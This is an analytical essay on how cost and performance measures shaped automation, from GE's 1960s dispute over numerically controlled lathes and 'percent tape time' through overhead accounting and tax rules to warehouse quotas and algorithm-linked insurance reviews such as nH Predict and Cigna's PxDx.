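GE's Lynn plant, the River Works, employed about 10,000 industrial workers and made products including small aircraft engines. GE placed its NC lathe operators in grade R-17, two levels below conventional lathe operators (R-19), although the two groups often did the same work. The company told Local 201 of the International Union of Electrical Workers that "the automatic operation takes out the individual's judgment." The union replied that operators still had to notice a bad set-up, correct for tool wear and stop the machine when something went wrong.

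The low grade may have helped cause the poor results GE was trying to fix. Newcomers took the NC jobs and transferred to better-paid ones as soon as they could, often before they had learned to run the machines properly. Scrap was high and the machines stood idle too often. Managers with production quotas began quietly paying some operators at R-19.

On October 6, 1964, the NC operators walked out after learning that two of them were getting the higher rate. The strike lasted a week and eventually involved about 600 people. GE agreed to review the grade, but its own specialist found R-17 correct, and the company refused to show the union the report. In January 1965 the whole plant went on strike for 28 days.

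GE had a reasonable complaint about turnover. It had offered R-19 in return for new rules on layoffs and transfers, which would have kept trained operators in the NC area and stopped workers with more seniority from displacing them. The union saw this as an attack on seniority and argued that better pay would keep people in the jobs anyway. In the settlement, GE granted R-19, and the union promised only to negotiate over transfers and put the result to its members, who voted it down and kept the raise.

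### A measure that rewarded slow cutting

Production didn't improve much after the strike. GE judged the NC area by "percent tape time", the share of recorded working time during which the tape controlled the machine, and managers wanted it to reach 80 percent. The measure was meant to keep expensive equipment busy, which GE needed to do because an NC machine cost far more to own than a conventional one, even when idle.

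Percent tape time was a bad way to measure it. Take a job with 30 minutes under the tape and 10 minutes of loading and checking. An operator could change the score in several ways:

| What the operator does | Minutes under tape | Other minutes | Percent tape time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the job as planned | 30 | 10 | 75.0% |
| Turns the override down to 80 percent | 37.5 | 10 | 78.9% |
| Spends five more minutes measuring the part | 30 | 15 | 66.7% |
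| Finds a better cutting path that saves six minutes | 24 | 10 | 70.6% |

An operator who slows down for no reason gets the best score, while one who finds a faster way to make the part scores worse than if they had left the program alone. The workers at Lynn understood this kind of weakness. When GE sent time-study experts to check on them, the workers sometimes ran a rough-cutting cycle on a finishing job, stretching 20 minutes of work to an hour and a half.

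Managers increased the pressure, and some operators stopped doing anything beyond what their job required. They no longer cleaned lint out of the tape reader, helped to diagnose faults or prevented smash-ups. "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers," some of them said. Scrap soared, which suggests that the unrecorded work had mattered, but Noble also reports programming errors, scheduling problems and suspected sabotage in the same period, which may also have contributed.

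### The Pilot Program

By 1968 GE had 52 NC machines at Lynn, worth more than $5 million, and planned to double the number. A team of managers looked into why the area performed so badly. They concluded that the main problem was how GE had structured the operators' jobs, and proposed an experiment.

The Pilot Program began that fall with seven lathes, 21 operators, three lead operators and no foreman. The "pilots" chose their own lunch breaks, received a 10 percent bonus, and overlapped with the next shift by 18 minutes to pass on information. They were also to take on much of the work that operators elsewhere did without acknowledgment, such as debugging tapes, inspecting the first piece of a batch, diagnosing faults and doing minor maintenance. GE was abolishing piecework for about 120 well-paid workers in the same part of the plant, and it also hoped the program would make this easier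 for the union to accept.

Before the program started, the union asked for the current figures on scrap and downtime, so that both sides could tell later whether anything had changed. GE said the data weren't available.

The pilots worked with programmers to correct tapes, developed new cutting paths and methods for changing tools, and set up their own supply of gauges. In interviews after six months, some managers said that productivity and quality were up, while others said that quality was lousy and utilization no better. In September 1969 a national strike shut the program down for 101 days. Supervisors ran the machines during the strike, and the returning workers found a quarter of a million dollars' worth of parts that needed reworking. Because the supervisors had little practice, the faulty parts show that the work took skill, but not that the Pilot Program had improved it.

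In June 1970 GE gave the workers in its pilot program control over scheduling, paperwork and job assignments. Noble reports that output and machine utilization rose immediately. The following year GE extended the program to about 60 people, paying the original participants a 16 percent bonus and the new ones 10 percent for the same work. The union wanted equal pay for all of them and asked GE to include the conventional machines in the program.

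GE refused, and in early 1974 announced that it would end the program. It then allowed a further trial, but brought back the foremen and the fixed lunch periods and made the shift overlap optional. The measurements got worse. Managers took this as a sign that the pilots couldn't manage themselves, although the trial had removed most of the self-management. In February 1975 GE gave notice that the program was over. The plant manager, D. W. Cameron, had told the union the year before that no one person had made the decision and that "the measurements did." The operators went back to plain R-19, and the bonus disappeared in stages by 1979.

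### Did the Pilot Program work?

The surviving estimates of what the program saved or cost conflict. Its manager, Austin De Groat, calculated a net saving of $190,000 in 1970, while another manager estimated in 1974 that it was costing $800,000 a year. The program had grown in the meantime, and the two numbers cannot be reconciled without knowing what each man counted. Despite the saving he had calculated, De Groat wrote in 1971 that the program had made operators happier but not "significantly more productive", and complained that GE had never set up a measurement that suited the workers, the company and the union.

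R. D. Grimes, a vice president at General Motors who visited in 1972, was more impressed. He reported less scrap and rework, lower turnover, no grievances, and an NC area that was no longer a bottleneck. He had no obvious stake in the program and recommended that GM try something similar. But he relied on what people at Lynn told him, and he noted that GE's managers couldn't prove that costs had fallen because nobody had established a baseline.

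GE's strongest evidence against the program was a comparison of pilots with other operators who worked on the same parts over the same period. It found no increase in machine utilization. The comparison was sensible, and the union had no data to counter it, but GE was still measuring utilization by percent tape time. If the pilots had used their new cutting paths to finish parts sooner, their score could easily have stayed flat or fallen. The union objected to the measure at the time and pointed out that it also left out short runs, new parts and poor scheduling.

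Noble concludes that GE knowingly sacrificed profitable production to keep control of the shop. The company's internal correspondence partly supports him. In 1971 Don Sorenson, a manager at corporate headquarters, asked about the long-range implications of "delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees", especially in a unionized plant. But he also asked whether GE was paying too much and whether anyone could identify the economics. Nobody could, so it is hard to see how GE could have known it was giving up a profit. Control plainly mattered to the decision, and the cost of extending the bonus to other workers probably did too.

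For a 1984 report, researchers at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, visited firms that used programmable automation. They found "some, but limited, evidence" that organizing such work to improve the work environment made the work more efficient and the workers more motivated. This makes the pilots' account plausible but doesn't show that it was right about Lynn.

When the program ended, GE brought in two foremen and a production scheduler to take over the scheduling and discipline that the pilots had been responsible for, at least in theory. Cameron told his staff that he had done this by changing the duties of other salaried staff, without adding to the official count of indirect employees. Noble takes this as a hint that the program had been paying for itself. But the work may just have come out of other people's time, which a count of employees would not show.

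## How did overhead rules make replacing labor look cheaper than it was?

The official count of indirect employees at Lynn may have hidden some of the cost of supervision. How a company treated indirect costs mattered even more when it was deciding whether to buy a machine. Many companies charged rent, supervision and other shared costs to jobs in proportion to direct labor. An engineer who proposed to save an hour of a machinist's time could then claim to save a share of the rent as well, although the rent would stay the same.

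Government auditors found this error in the Defense Department's purchases of NC machines in the 1970s. Other common errors worked against automation, but they tended to affect different machines, so the two kinds didn't simply cancel out.

### What an overhead rate does to a comparison

To set an overhead rate, an accountant divides a year's shared costs by the year's direct labor hours. A hypothetical shop with $180,000 of shared costs and 6,000 hours of direct labor would have a rate of $30 an hour. If its machinists earn $10 an hour, the accountant counts each hour of their labor as costing $40.

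Only $6 of the $30, for things like power and small tools, varies with the hours people work. The other $24 covers fixed costs such as rent, insurance and the manager's salary, which are the same whether the shop's machinists work 6,000 hours or 5,400.

An engineer now proposes a machine that would save 600 hours and cost $15,000 a year. It would also need $8,000 a year of programming and upkeep, but another department would pay for those, so the engineer leaves them out of the proposal.

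| | On paper | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved (600 × $10) | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Variable overhead saved (600 × $6) | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Fixed overhead "saved" (600 × $24) | $14,400 | $0 |
| Cost of the machine | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
| Programming and upkeep | $0 | −$8,000 |
| Result for the year | +$9,000 | −$13,400 |

The machine has to save about 1,440 hours a year to pay for itself ($23,000 ÷ $16), but under the overhead rules it appears to need only 375 ($15,000 ÷ $40). Any machine with these costs that saves between 375 and 1,440 hours a year will look like a good investment but lose money.

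The shop still has to pay the $14,400 of fixed cost that the machine "saved", and it now has only 5,400 labor hours to charge it to. The fixed part of the rate rises from $24.00 to $26.67, so every remaining hour of labor looks more expensive, and so does the case for replacing it:

| Machines already bought | Labor hours left | Overhead rate | Paper gain from the next machine | Actual loss from the next machine |
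|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | $30.00 | $9,000 | $13,400 |
| 1 | 5,400 | $32.67 | $10,600 | $13,400 |
| 2 | 4,800 | $36.00 | $12,600 | $13,400 |
| 5 | 3,000 | $54.00 | $23,400 | $13,400 |

By the time the shop considers a sixth machine, it is losing $67,000 a year on the first five, yet the sixth looks more than twice as good as the first did. If accountants also add the programming department's costs to the machinists' overhead, the overhead rate rises even faster.

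How much of the overhead is fixed depends on how far ahead the shop looks. Over ten years it might move to a smaller building or manage with one fewer supervisor. But even if it could eventually avoid all $24, the machine would save $24,000 a year and cost $23,000, for a gain of $1,000. The rest of the $9,000 exists only because another department pays for the programming. (A firm can make the same mistake with an AI agent if someone else's budget covers the checking.) The wages are saved only if the shop stops paying them or has other work for the machinists. If they stay on with nothing to do, the yearly loss grows to $19,400.

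Charging overhead by labor hours was a reasonable shortcut when labor was the largest manufacturing cost. In highly automated plants, direct labor could be 5 percent of total cost or less. If overhead is 45 percent, this method assigns nine dollars of overhead to every dollar of wages, so a small saving in labor looks much larger than it is. Harold Strickland Jr. of General Electric conceded that figuring overhead as a fixed percentage of direct labor "has no significance in many highly automated operations".

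### What auditors found in defense plants

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, looked at how the military bought and used NC machines. The Defense Department owned about $300 million worth of them in 1973. For GAO's *Numerically Controlled Industrial Equipment* (1974), auditors visited plants in each military service and two private contractors.

Plants usually justified a purchase on a standard worksheet that compared the cost of running the old and new equipment. The instructions specifically required them to list other costs of an NC machine. Most of the plants had spent more on programmers, computer support and training, but none of them listed these costs. One plant went through the parts made on its old machines until it found enough labor savings to show a five-year payback. Another claimed a $65,000 saving on tooling that it apparently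 already owned.

GAO's *Use Of Numerically Controlled Equipment Can Increase Productivity In Defense Plants* (1975) found that labor was usually the largest saving in a plant's justification for buying the equipment. Most plants valued that labor at the standard shop rate, which included indirect labor and some fixed overhead. But a plant saved only the machinist's pay and fringe benefits, which might come to only about $7.50 an hour. The review also noted that plants often had no support for the factors in these calculations, and that the factors "can be easily adjusted to result in a favorable justification".

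The productivity claims could be just as optimistic. Some justifications rested on the assumption that one NC machine would do the work of ten conventional ones. In a survey by the Numerical Control Society, the average gain ranged from 84 percent for boring to 267 percent for five-axis milling, so one NC machine did the work of roughly two to four conventional ones.

Even a realistic gain saved little money if the machine stood idle. GAO's cost model for aircraft plants assumed that an NC machine cost $204,000 on average and did the work of three conventional ones. In the model, a plant running one shift a day lost money unless it had at least ten NC machines. A plant that ran 12 machines for half a shift lost about $180,000 a year, while on two shifts the savings grew quickly with each machine after the first. In 1973, only 44 percent of the machines in government-run plants were in productive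 use for more than 2,000 hours, or roughly one full shift a day. The auditors warned that these figures were rough, and they lacked data for about a third of the machines.

Some plants used their machines so little because they lacked the support that the worksheets left out. The Norfolk Naval Shipyard programmed all its parts by hand until 1973. This took so long that the shipyard often made the parts on conventional machines instead, and it ran the NC machines for only half a shift a day. Warner Robins Air Logistics Center in Georgia had eight NC machines, four programmers and poor computer support, and had programmed only 46 parts since its NC work began. Leaving programmers out of the cost estimate made the machines look cheaper and probably made it easier to buy them without arranging for enough programming.

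Managers could have caught these errors by comparing the promised savings with the results, and the rules generally required them to. But 48 percent of the government-run plants and 39 percent of the contractors that answered GAO's questionnaire had no system for doing so.

Some of the checks that plants did make repeated the original mistake. At the Oklahoma City Air Materiel Area, a study of 19 items put the labor savings at $99,400 by one method and $2 million by another, which used a shop rate two and a half times the actual one. The study also omitted programming costs and savings on scrap and fixtures, so neither figure is much use. At Rock Island Arsenal, Army auditors reviewed eight follow-up reports and found inflated rates for indirect labor. Once they corrected the rates, three of the eight machines had saved less than 85 percent of what the arsenal had promised.

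The problem extended beyond NC. GAO's *Full Potential To Achieve Savings By Investing In Fast Payback Productivity Enhancing* (1978) examined 40 purchases under a program for equipment that was supposed to pay for itself within two years. In 31 cases the savings were invalid or the plant couldn't support them. One plant bought a $13,500 floor-cleaning machine so that one janitor could do the work of two, but then had to add a janitor to run it.

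These reports are good evidence that the cost comparisons were unreliable, but they don't show that the military bought too many NC machines. GAO thought the military should consider buying more. From 1970 to 1972 the Defense Department bought 192 NC machines and 3,356 conventional ones, and one of the 90 pieces of equipment in Rock Island's plans for 1974 and 1975 was NC. The auditors expected NC to pay off almost every time if plants justified the machines accurately and used them as much as planned.

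Many machines were worth buying even without the inflated labor rate. An Army agency recommended a $65,000 NC punch that would save 10,000 hours a year and pay for itself in about six months. That payback period implies a labor rate of about $13 an hour. At $7.50 an hour, the punch would still pay for itself in under 11 months, leaving aside programming and upkeep. The inflated rate mattered most for machines that saved much less labor per dollar.

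### Engineers who would mechanize anyway

The people making these comparisons often preferred machines. For *The Impact of the Labor Market upon the Design and Selection* (1968), the economist Michael Piore surveyed 18 plants and 11 corporate headquarters about how manufacturing engineers chose equipment. Almost all the engineers distrusted hourly workers and admitted that they tended to replace them with machines when they had discretion. One said that if labor came out slightly cheaper, "I would mechanize anyway."

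Customers also complained to Piore that equipment vendors always underestimated how many workers a machine would need. One vendor said this was probably true because the estimates came from ideal engineering standards. Tape time had the same problem, but here the ideal standard affected the decision to buy the machine as well as its operator's pay and rating.

An engineer who favors machines in close cases does limited damage if the costs are accurate. But a labor-based overhead rate makes a machine that loses $13,400 a year look clearly worth buying. The engineer can recommend it in good faith, and a manager who checks the arithmetic will find no errors.

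Piore's engineers may have had sound reasons for some of their distrust. Strikes, turnover and absences cost money, and a comparison of hourly costs could easily leave them out. The engineers' remarks are compatible with Noble's view that managers automated partly to gain control, but they don't show how often the engineers' preference led to a bad purchase.

### Hitachi's deliberate use of the same rule

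By the 1980s, American accounting experts widely considered direct labor a poor basis for allocating overhead. In 1988, the Japanese accounting scholar Toshiro Hiromoto described how Hitachi deliberately used direct labor for this purpose. According to Webb's (2001) summary of his account, Hitachi wanted to cut direct labor to lower its costs and improve its long-term competitiveness. Charging overhead by labor hours gave its managers a stronger reason to automate.

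Hitachi was in effect taxing its own departments for using labor. In the invented shop, a department pays $10 to the worker and $30 in overhead to the company for each hour of labor. By automating, the department avoids the $30 charge, even if the company as a whole saves only $6 of it. A firm might accept some such losses if it expected its engineers to learn from early automation or quality to improve.

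Hiromoto found other factories that used overhead to influence behavior, as Rodriguiz (2001) describes in *Restoring the relevance of management accounting*, drawing on a later article. One factory charged overhead according to the number of parts in a product, with more for nonstandard parts, so that designers would use fewer and more standard ones. In the late 1980s this rule began to make one of the factory's main products look less profitable, because a two-horsepower air conditioner had as many standard parts as a five-horsepower model but sold for a very different price. Managers replaced the rule with one based on the number of employees and on sales.

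Those managers noticed when the rule stopped serving its purpose, partly because they had never believed it measured cost exactly. American managers who used the same kind of rate to calculate savings had less reason to look for a problem. But a deliberately chosen incentive can still be a bad one, and Hiromoto's account, as Webb summarizes it, gives no figures on whether the automation at Hitachi paid off. A department manager there who saw only the overhead charge could still have bought a machine that lost the company money.

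### When accounting held automation back

Robert Kaplan, an accounting professor at Harvard Business School, thought American companies were automating too little. In *Must CIM Be Justified by Faith Alone?* (1986), an article about computer-integrated manufacturing, he argued that companies demanded too quick a payback and ignored benefits that were hard to measure.

A company that requires a short payback period can reject very good investments. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and saves $25,000 a year for ten years. It takes four years to pay for itself, so a company that requires payback within three years will reject it, even though it returns about 21 percent a year.

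The unmeasured benefits could also be large. GAO's 1975 report listed faster response, better products and relief from the shortage of experienced machinists among the hard-to-measure savings from NC. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Accounting for Continuous Improvement* describes an instruments division that cut the average time to make a product from 25 weeks to seven days by 1987, and cut inventory by 80 percent. That example isn't specifically about automation, but it shows how much a company could gain without recording any savings in labor hours.

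Other rules discouraged automation more directly. GAO found in 1978 that a civil service supervisor's grade depended partly on how many people they managed, so buying a labor-saving machine could lead to a demotion. At one site, staff identified five items that qualified for the fast-payback program but didn't use the program's money to buy them, because they would have had to track the savings.

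Kaplan was probably right that poor accounting blocked some useful machines, which is consistent with the evidence that it made others look too good. Suppose the invented shop is also considering an inspection machine that costs $15,000 a year and prevents $20,000 of scrap but saves no labor. If the shop doesn't count the scrap, a machine that gains $5,000 a year seems to lose $15,000. The shop would reject it and buy the one that saves 600 hours of labor and loses $13,400. Together, these errors favored machines that replaced workers over machines that improved the work in other ways.

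A strict payback rule could still stop some of the bad purchases, because labor-saving machines had to pass it too. None of these sources measures the combined effect across American industry.

### Activity-based costing and its limits

Kaplan helped develop an alternative called activity-based costing. Instead of spreading all overhead over labor hours, an accountant:

1. lists the activities that use shared resources, such as programming or setting up machines;
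2. works out what each activity costs;
3. chooses a measure of how much each product uses it, such as the number of programs;
4. charges each product for its use.

Suppose a shop makes brackets by hand, using 1,000 hours of labor, and housings on NC machines, using 100. Its programming office costs $22,000 a year and writes 22 programs, all for the housings. If the shop allocates this cost by labor hours, the rate is $20 an hour, so it charges $20,000 to the brackets, which need no programs, and only $2,000 to the housings. Under activity-based costing, it charges $1,000 for each program, so the full $22,000 goes to the housings and none to the brackets.

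This would have supplied much of what GAO found missing from the worksheets, but it would not automatically have corrected the treatment of fixed costs. If a shop divides a supervisor's $50,000 salary among 500 machine setups, each setup is assigned $100. An engineer who eliminates 100 setups will seem to save $10,000, although the supervisor still earns $50,000. Before buying a machine, managers still need to work out which payments would stop.

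Activity-based costing also depends on listing the right activities. At Westinghouse, John Glavin spent part of his time repairing faulty tapes. If the accountant's list leaves out tape repair, that time will be recorded as "running the machine", and the programming office's mistakes will look like a cost of operating labor. The method works best when people already know about the work and can say roughly how long it takes.

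Some early critics of labor-based overhead came to doubt that better numbers would be enough. H. Thomas Johnson wrote the influential *Relevance Lost* (1987) with Kaplan. His *Managing by Remote Control* (1991) traced the need for formal reporting to the Industrial Revolution, when businesses became too large for one person to gather all the information. Johnson and Kaplan later disagreed publicly about managing by numerical targets. According to strategy+business, Kaplan considered it essential to profitability, while Johnson thought it fundamentally dangerous.

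Johnson's worry is reasonable when people can improve a number without improving the work, as they could with percent tape time at Lynn. But companies will still compare the costs of machines and workers, and going back to a labor-based rate would only bring back its errors. Companies can also adopt activity-based costing in part. Shimizu's *Cost Allocation Systems* describes Japanese firms that combine it with traditional costing by department, while mostly keeping the older system's structure.

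### Taxes on labor and equipment

An overhead rate can cause a firm to misjudge how much it would save by replacing a worker. Taxes change the actual savings, so even a firm with perfect accounts can automate work that people could do at a lower cost to society.

Suppose a worker would do a job for $75, but taxes raise the employer's cost to $100. A machine could do it for $85, or $90 with tax. The employer saves $10 by choosing the machine, even though it costs $10 more than the worker before tax.

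Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the American tax system creates this kind of gap. They put the effective tax on labor above 28.5 percent. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* reports another version of their estimates, in which labor was taxed at about 25 percent over 40 years. The rate on equipment, software and structures fell from 15 percent in the 1990s to about 5 percent over the most recent 20 years.

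Using an economic model, the three economists estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by 4.02 percent and labor's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. In practice, no one could know these effects to two decimal places, and the results depend on the model's assumption that much of the automation at the margin replaces workers while adding little to productivity.

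Critics dispute that assumption. The Tax Foundation, a tax-policy think tank, uses the example of self-checkout machines to argue that the economists overlook the useful things cashiers can do once freed from the checkout. *How MIT's Work of the Future Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, also disputes the economists' comparison of tax rates and argues that taxing equipment more heavily would slow wage growth. Both objections are strongest for machines that greatly increase output and weaker for machines that firms buy mainly because of the tax difference, since those machines probably add the least.

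Much of the argument concerns depreciation, the deduction a firm takes for the cost of its equipment. A firm that spreads the cost of a $100,000 machine evenly over ten years deducts $10,000 a year. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, it saves $2,100 in tax each year. The ten years of savings are worth about $14,100 today if the firm discounts future money at 8 percent a year. If the firm can deduct the full cost immediately, it saves $21,000. "Bonus depreciation" lets firms deduct a large part of the cost in the first year, and Acemoglu and colleagues proposed reducing it.

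Congress did the opposite in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on July 4, 2025. The act lets firms deduct the full cost of eligible property in the first year if they acquire it after January 19, 2025. IRS (2026) guidance confirms that the change is permanent, and Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Notice* (2026) notes that it replaces a rule under which the first-year deduction was shrinking and due to expire. EY (2025) adds that the act also allows a full deduction for certain newly built real property, but makes the limits on deducting business interest less favorable to some taxpayers from 2026.

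The estimates for the 2010s don't measure the effect of this law. The law makes equipment cheaper after tax than the old schedule did, whether a machine replaces workers or helps them. But firms could already deduct wages in the year they paid them, so the corporate income tax now treats eligible machines much as it treats labor. Most of the remaining difference in tax treatment comes from payroll and personal income taxes on workers' pay, which Congress could reduce without raising taxes on machines.

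## How do machine-set targets govern workers and reviewers today?

Warehouses now apply a standard much like tape time to people who pick and pack goods, with a handheld scanner in place of the tape. Some health insurers and software companies have gone further and set machine-based targets for people whose job is to exercise judgment.

Quotas for how many items a warehouse picker must handle mainly risk exhaustion and injury. When reviewers are instead given a target for matching an algorithm, they miss it by disagreeing with the algorithm, which is part of their job. Such targets can leave them nominally checking the machine with little freedom to find it wrong.

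### Warehouse quotas

Each scan records when a worker handled an item. Software uses the scans to calculate an hourly rate and adds up the gaps between them, which Amazon has called "time off task". A target of 300 items an hour gives a worker 12 seconds for each. Someone who spends six minutes going to the bathroom has to work 11 percent faster for the other 54 minutes to meet it. A time-study analyst would normally have included an allowance for personal needs in the target.

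Amazon says it has no fixed quotas and judges workers by comparing them with others at their site over long periods. Such comparisons can be harder on workers than a fixed quota. If managers warn the slowest 5 percent of 1,000 workers, they will warn 50 people however fast everyone works, and anyone who speeds up to escape a warning pushes someone else toward one.

In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which Amazon's lawyer said the company's system generated productivity warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year. The company said supervisors could override the system.

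California's quota law took effect in January 2022 and New York's in June 2023. Both require large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota and of the penalty for missing it. Employers may not enforce a quota that keeps people from taking breaks or using the bathroom. In California, a worker can also ask for 90 days of their own speed records, and the employer has 21 days to supply them. New York lets workers see combined figures for colleagues doing similar work, which is particularly useful for challenging a standard based on how workers compare with each other.

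In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations, for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, arguing that comparing workers with their peers was not a quota. If that argument succeeded, an employer could avoid the law by ranking workers against each other instead of setting a numerical target.

The injury evidence is worrying but doesn't isolate the effect of the quotas. Staff of the Senate's health and labor committee reported in December 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, that linked pace to injuries. Amazon replied that a second internal team had found the study's methods invalid, and that its injury rate had fallen since 2019. Companies differ in what they ship and how carefully they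 report injuries, so comparing the same jobs under different quotas would be more convincing than comparing Amazon with the industry average.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the federal health coverage mainly for older Americans. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages care after a hospital stay for several of these plans. Its nH Predict software compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much the patient will improve, what help they will need at home, and how many days they will spend in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation.

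How far staff may depart from that estimate is in dispute. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physician medical directors, who make every denial without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies for coverage, but the company says they set the dates by their own clinical judgment.

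The medical news site STAT reported that employees had much less freedom. Its Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, describes an overall target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, with employees facing dismissal if they didn't follow it closely.

For a stay projected at 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. Because the target was an overall one, a long stay could presumably offset a short one, but random variation would still make the target hard to meet. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each with a projection of 16.6 days, and their actual stays have a standard deviation of 6 days. Even if the projection is exactly right on average, the standard deviation of the 20-patient average is 6 ÷ √20, or about 1.3 days. The average would be within 1 percent of the projection only about one time in ten. To get that close 95 percent of the time,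 the coordinator would need roughly 5,000 patients.

A 1 percent target could be a fair test of the forecast across a whole company, but a coordinator with 20 patients could meet it reliably only by influencing when those patients leave. The recorded stays would then match the forecast and make it look more accurate than it was.

UnitedHealth argued in court that the coordinators' performance metrics were irrelevant because coordinators don't deny care. But coordinators decide which cases reach a physician, and when. A coordinator under pressure to match the forecast might refer a patient on day 17 instead of approving another week. Even if the physician judged every referred case independently, patients would then lose coverage more often around the projected date. The magistrate judge found the coordinators' records "directly relevant". The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's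 *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators.

### What the denial figures show

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* citation for STAT's series includes the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. An algorithm estimated that she could leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan (not UnitedHealth), stopped paying. The timing is suspicious, but we can't infer from one case how often this happened.

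The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained broader figures for a majority staff report in October 2024. They cover prior authorization, in which the insurer decides whether to pay before the care begins:

| Requests to UnitedHealthcare | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care (after a hospital stay) | 8.7% | 22.7% |
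| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The report identifies 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed skilled nursing requests for UnitedHealthcare. But these figures concern admissions, while the reported 1 percent target concerned how long patients stayed. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions, and that an internal presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise. The presentation's notes described coordinators completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealth Group says in its court filing that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it for something before then.

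Later figures make it harder to blame the software alone. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, in Becker's, reports that naviHealth denied 73 percent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. Insurers also had a financial reason to deny post-acute facility care. In 2022, a skilled nursing stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits.

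The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined skilled nursing requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that the insurers denied 12 percent of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the ones they appealed. For every 1,000 requests, that means:

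- 120 denials
- about 22 appeals
- about 21 reversals
- about 98 denials that nobody appealed

Of naviHealth's denials that were appealed, 97 percent were reversed. This reflects very badly on the initial reviews, but it doesn't show that 97 percent of all the denials were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The same problem affects the "90 percent error rate" in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Potter (2026) pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that social media posts were still presenting that figure as breaking news in September 2026. The inspector general's figures also cover a period after UnitedHealth says it stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization.

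More denials can also mean better review. UnitedHealthcare tested a different tool, which sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for human review. According to its committee minutes, handling was faster, and denials rose because reviewers found evidence against approval that they had missed the first time. That could be true, but an insurer that saves money on each denial has a reason to accept this explanation too easily. An outside doctor could test it by reviewing a sample of the cases without knowing what the tool had recommended.

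### Where the nH Predict lawsuit stands

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The company denies that the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the company's health services arm, told Becker's the tool is "used as a guide" to the care a patient may need.

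In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A verdict could therefore establish who made the decisions without addressing whether they were medically right.

The March 2026 discovery order also covers documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not the tool's source code. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other policyholders. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August,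 the plaintiffs describe one measure of damages as the amount they overpaid for their insurance, and oppose UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defense against it.

The agency that runs Medicare told insurers in February 2024 that they could use software to predict a length of stay, but couldn't end coverage on the prediction alone. The rule doesn't settle how managers may use the prediction when they rate a coordinator. Two senators raised that problem in 2026, in letters to UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, includes the letter to Humana, in which the senators ask for any policies that keep predictive technology from "unduly influencing the work of human clinicians".

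### PxDx and the one-second review

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one the company accepts for the procedure billed. If it isn't, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who signs the denial. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 12 doctors.

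Doctors at Cigna could approve a batch of PxDx denials in seconds, but to disagree with one they had to open the file and read it. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50. This made agreeing with PxDx much easier than disagreeing, though the reporting doesn't describe a quota for agreement.

The speed alone doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. If a plan plainly excludes a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor may have little to add, but then the doctor's signature adds little assurance either. It would be more useful to know how many of the denials a doctor would reverse after reading the file, which can't be worked out from the average time.

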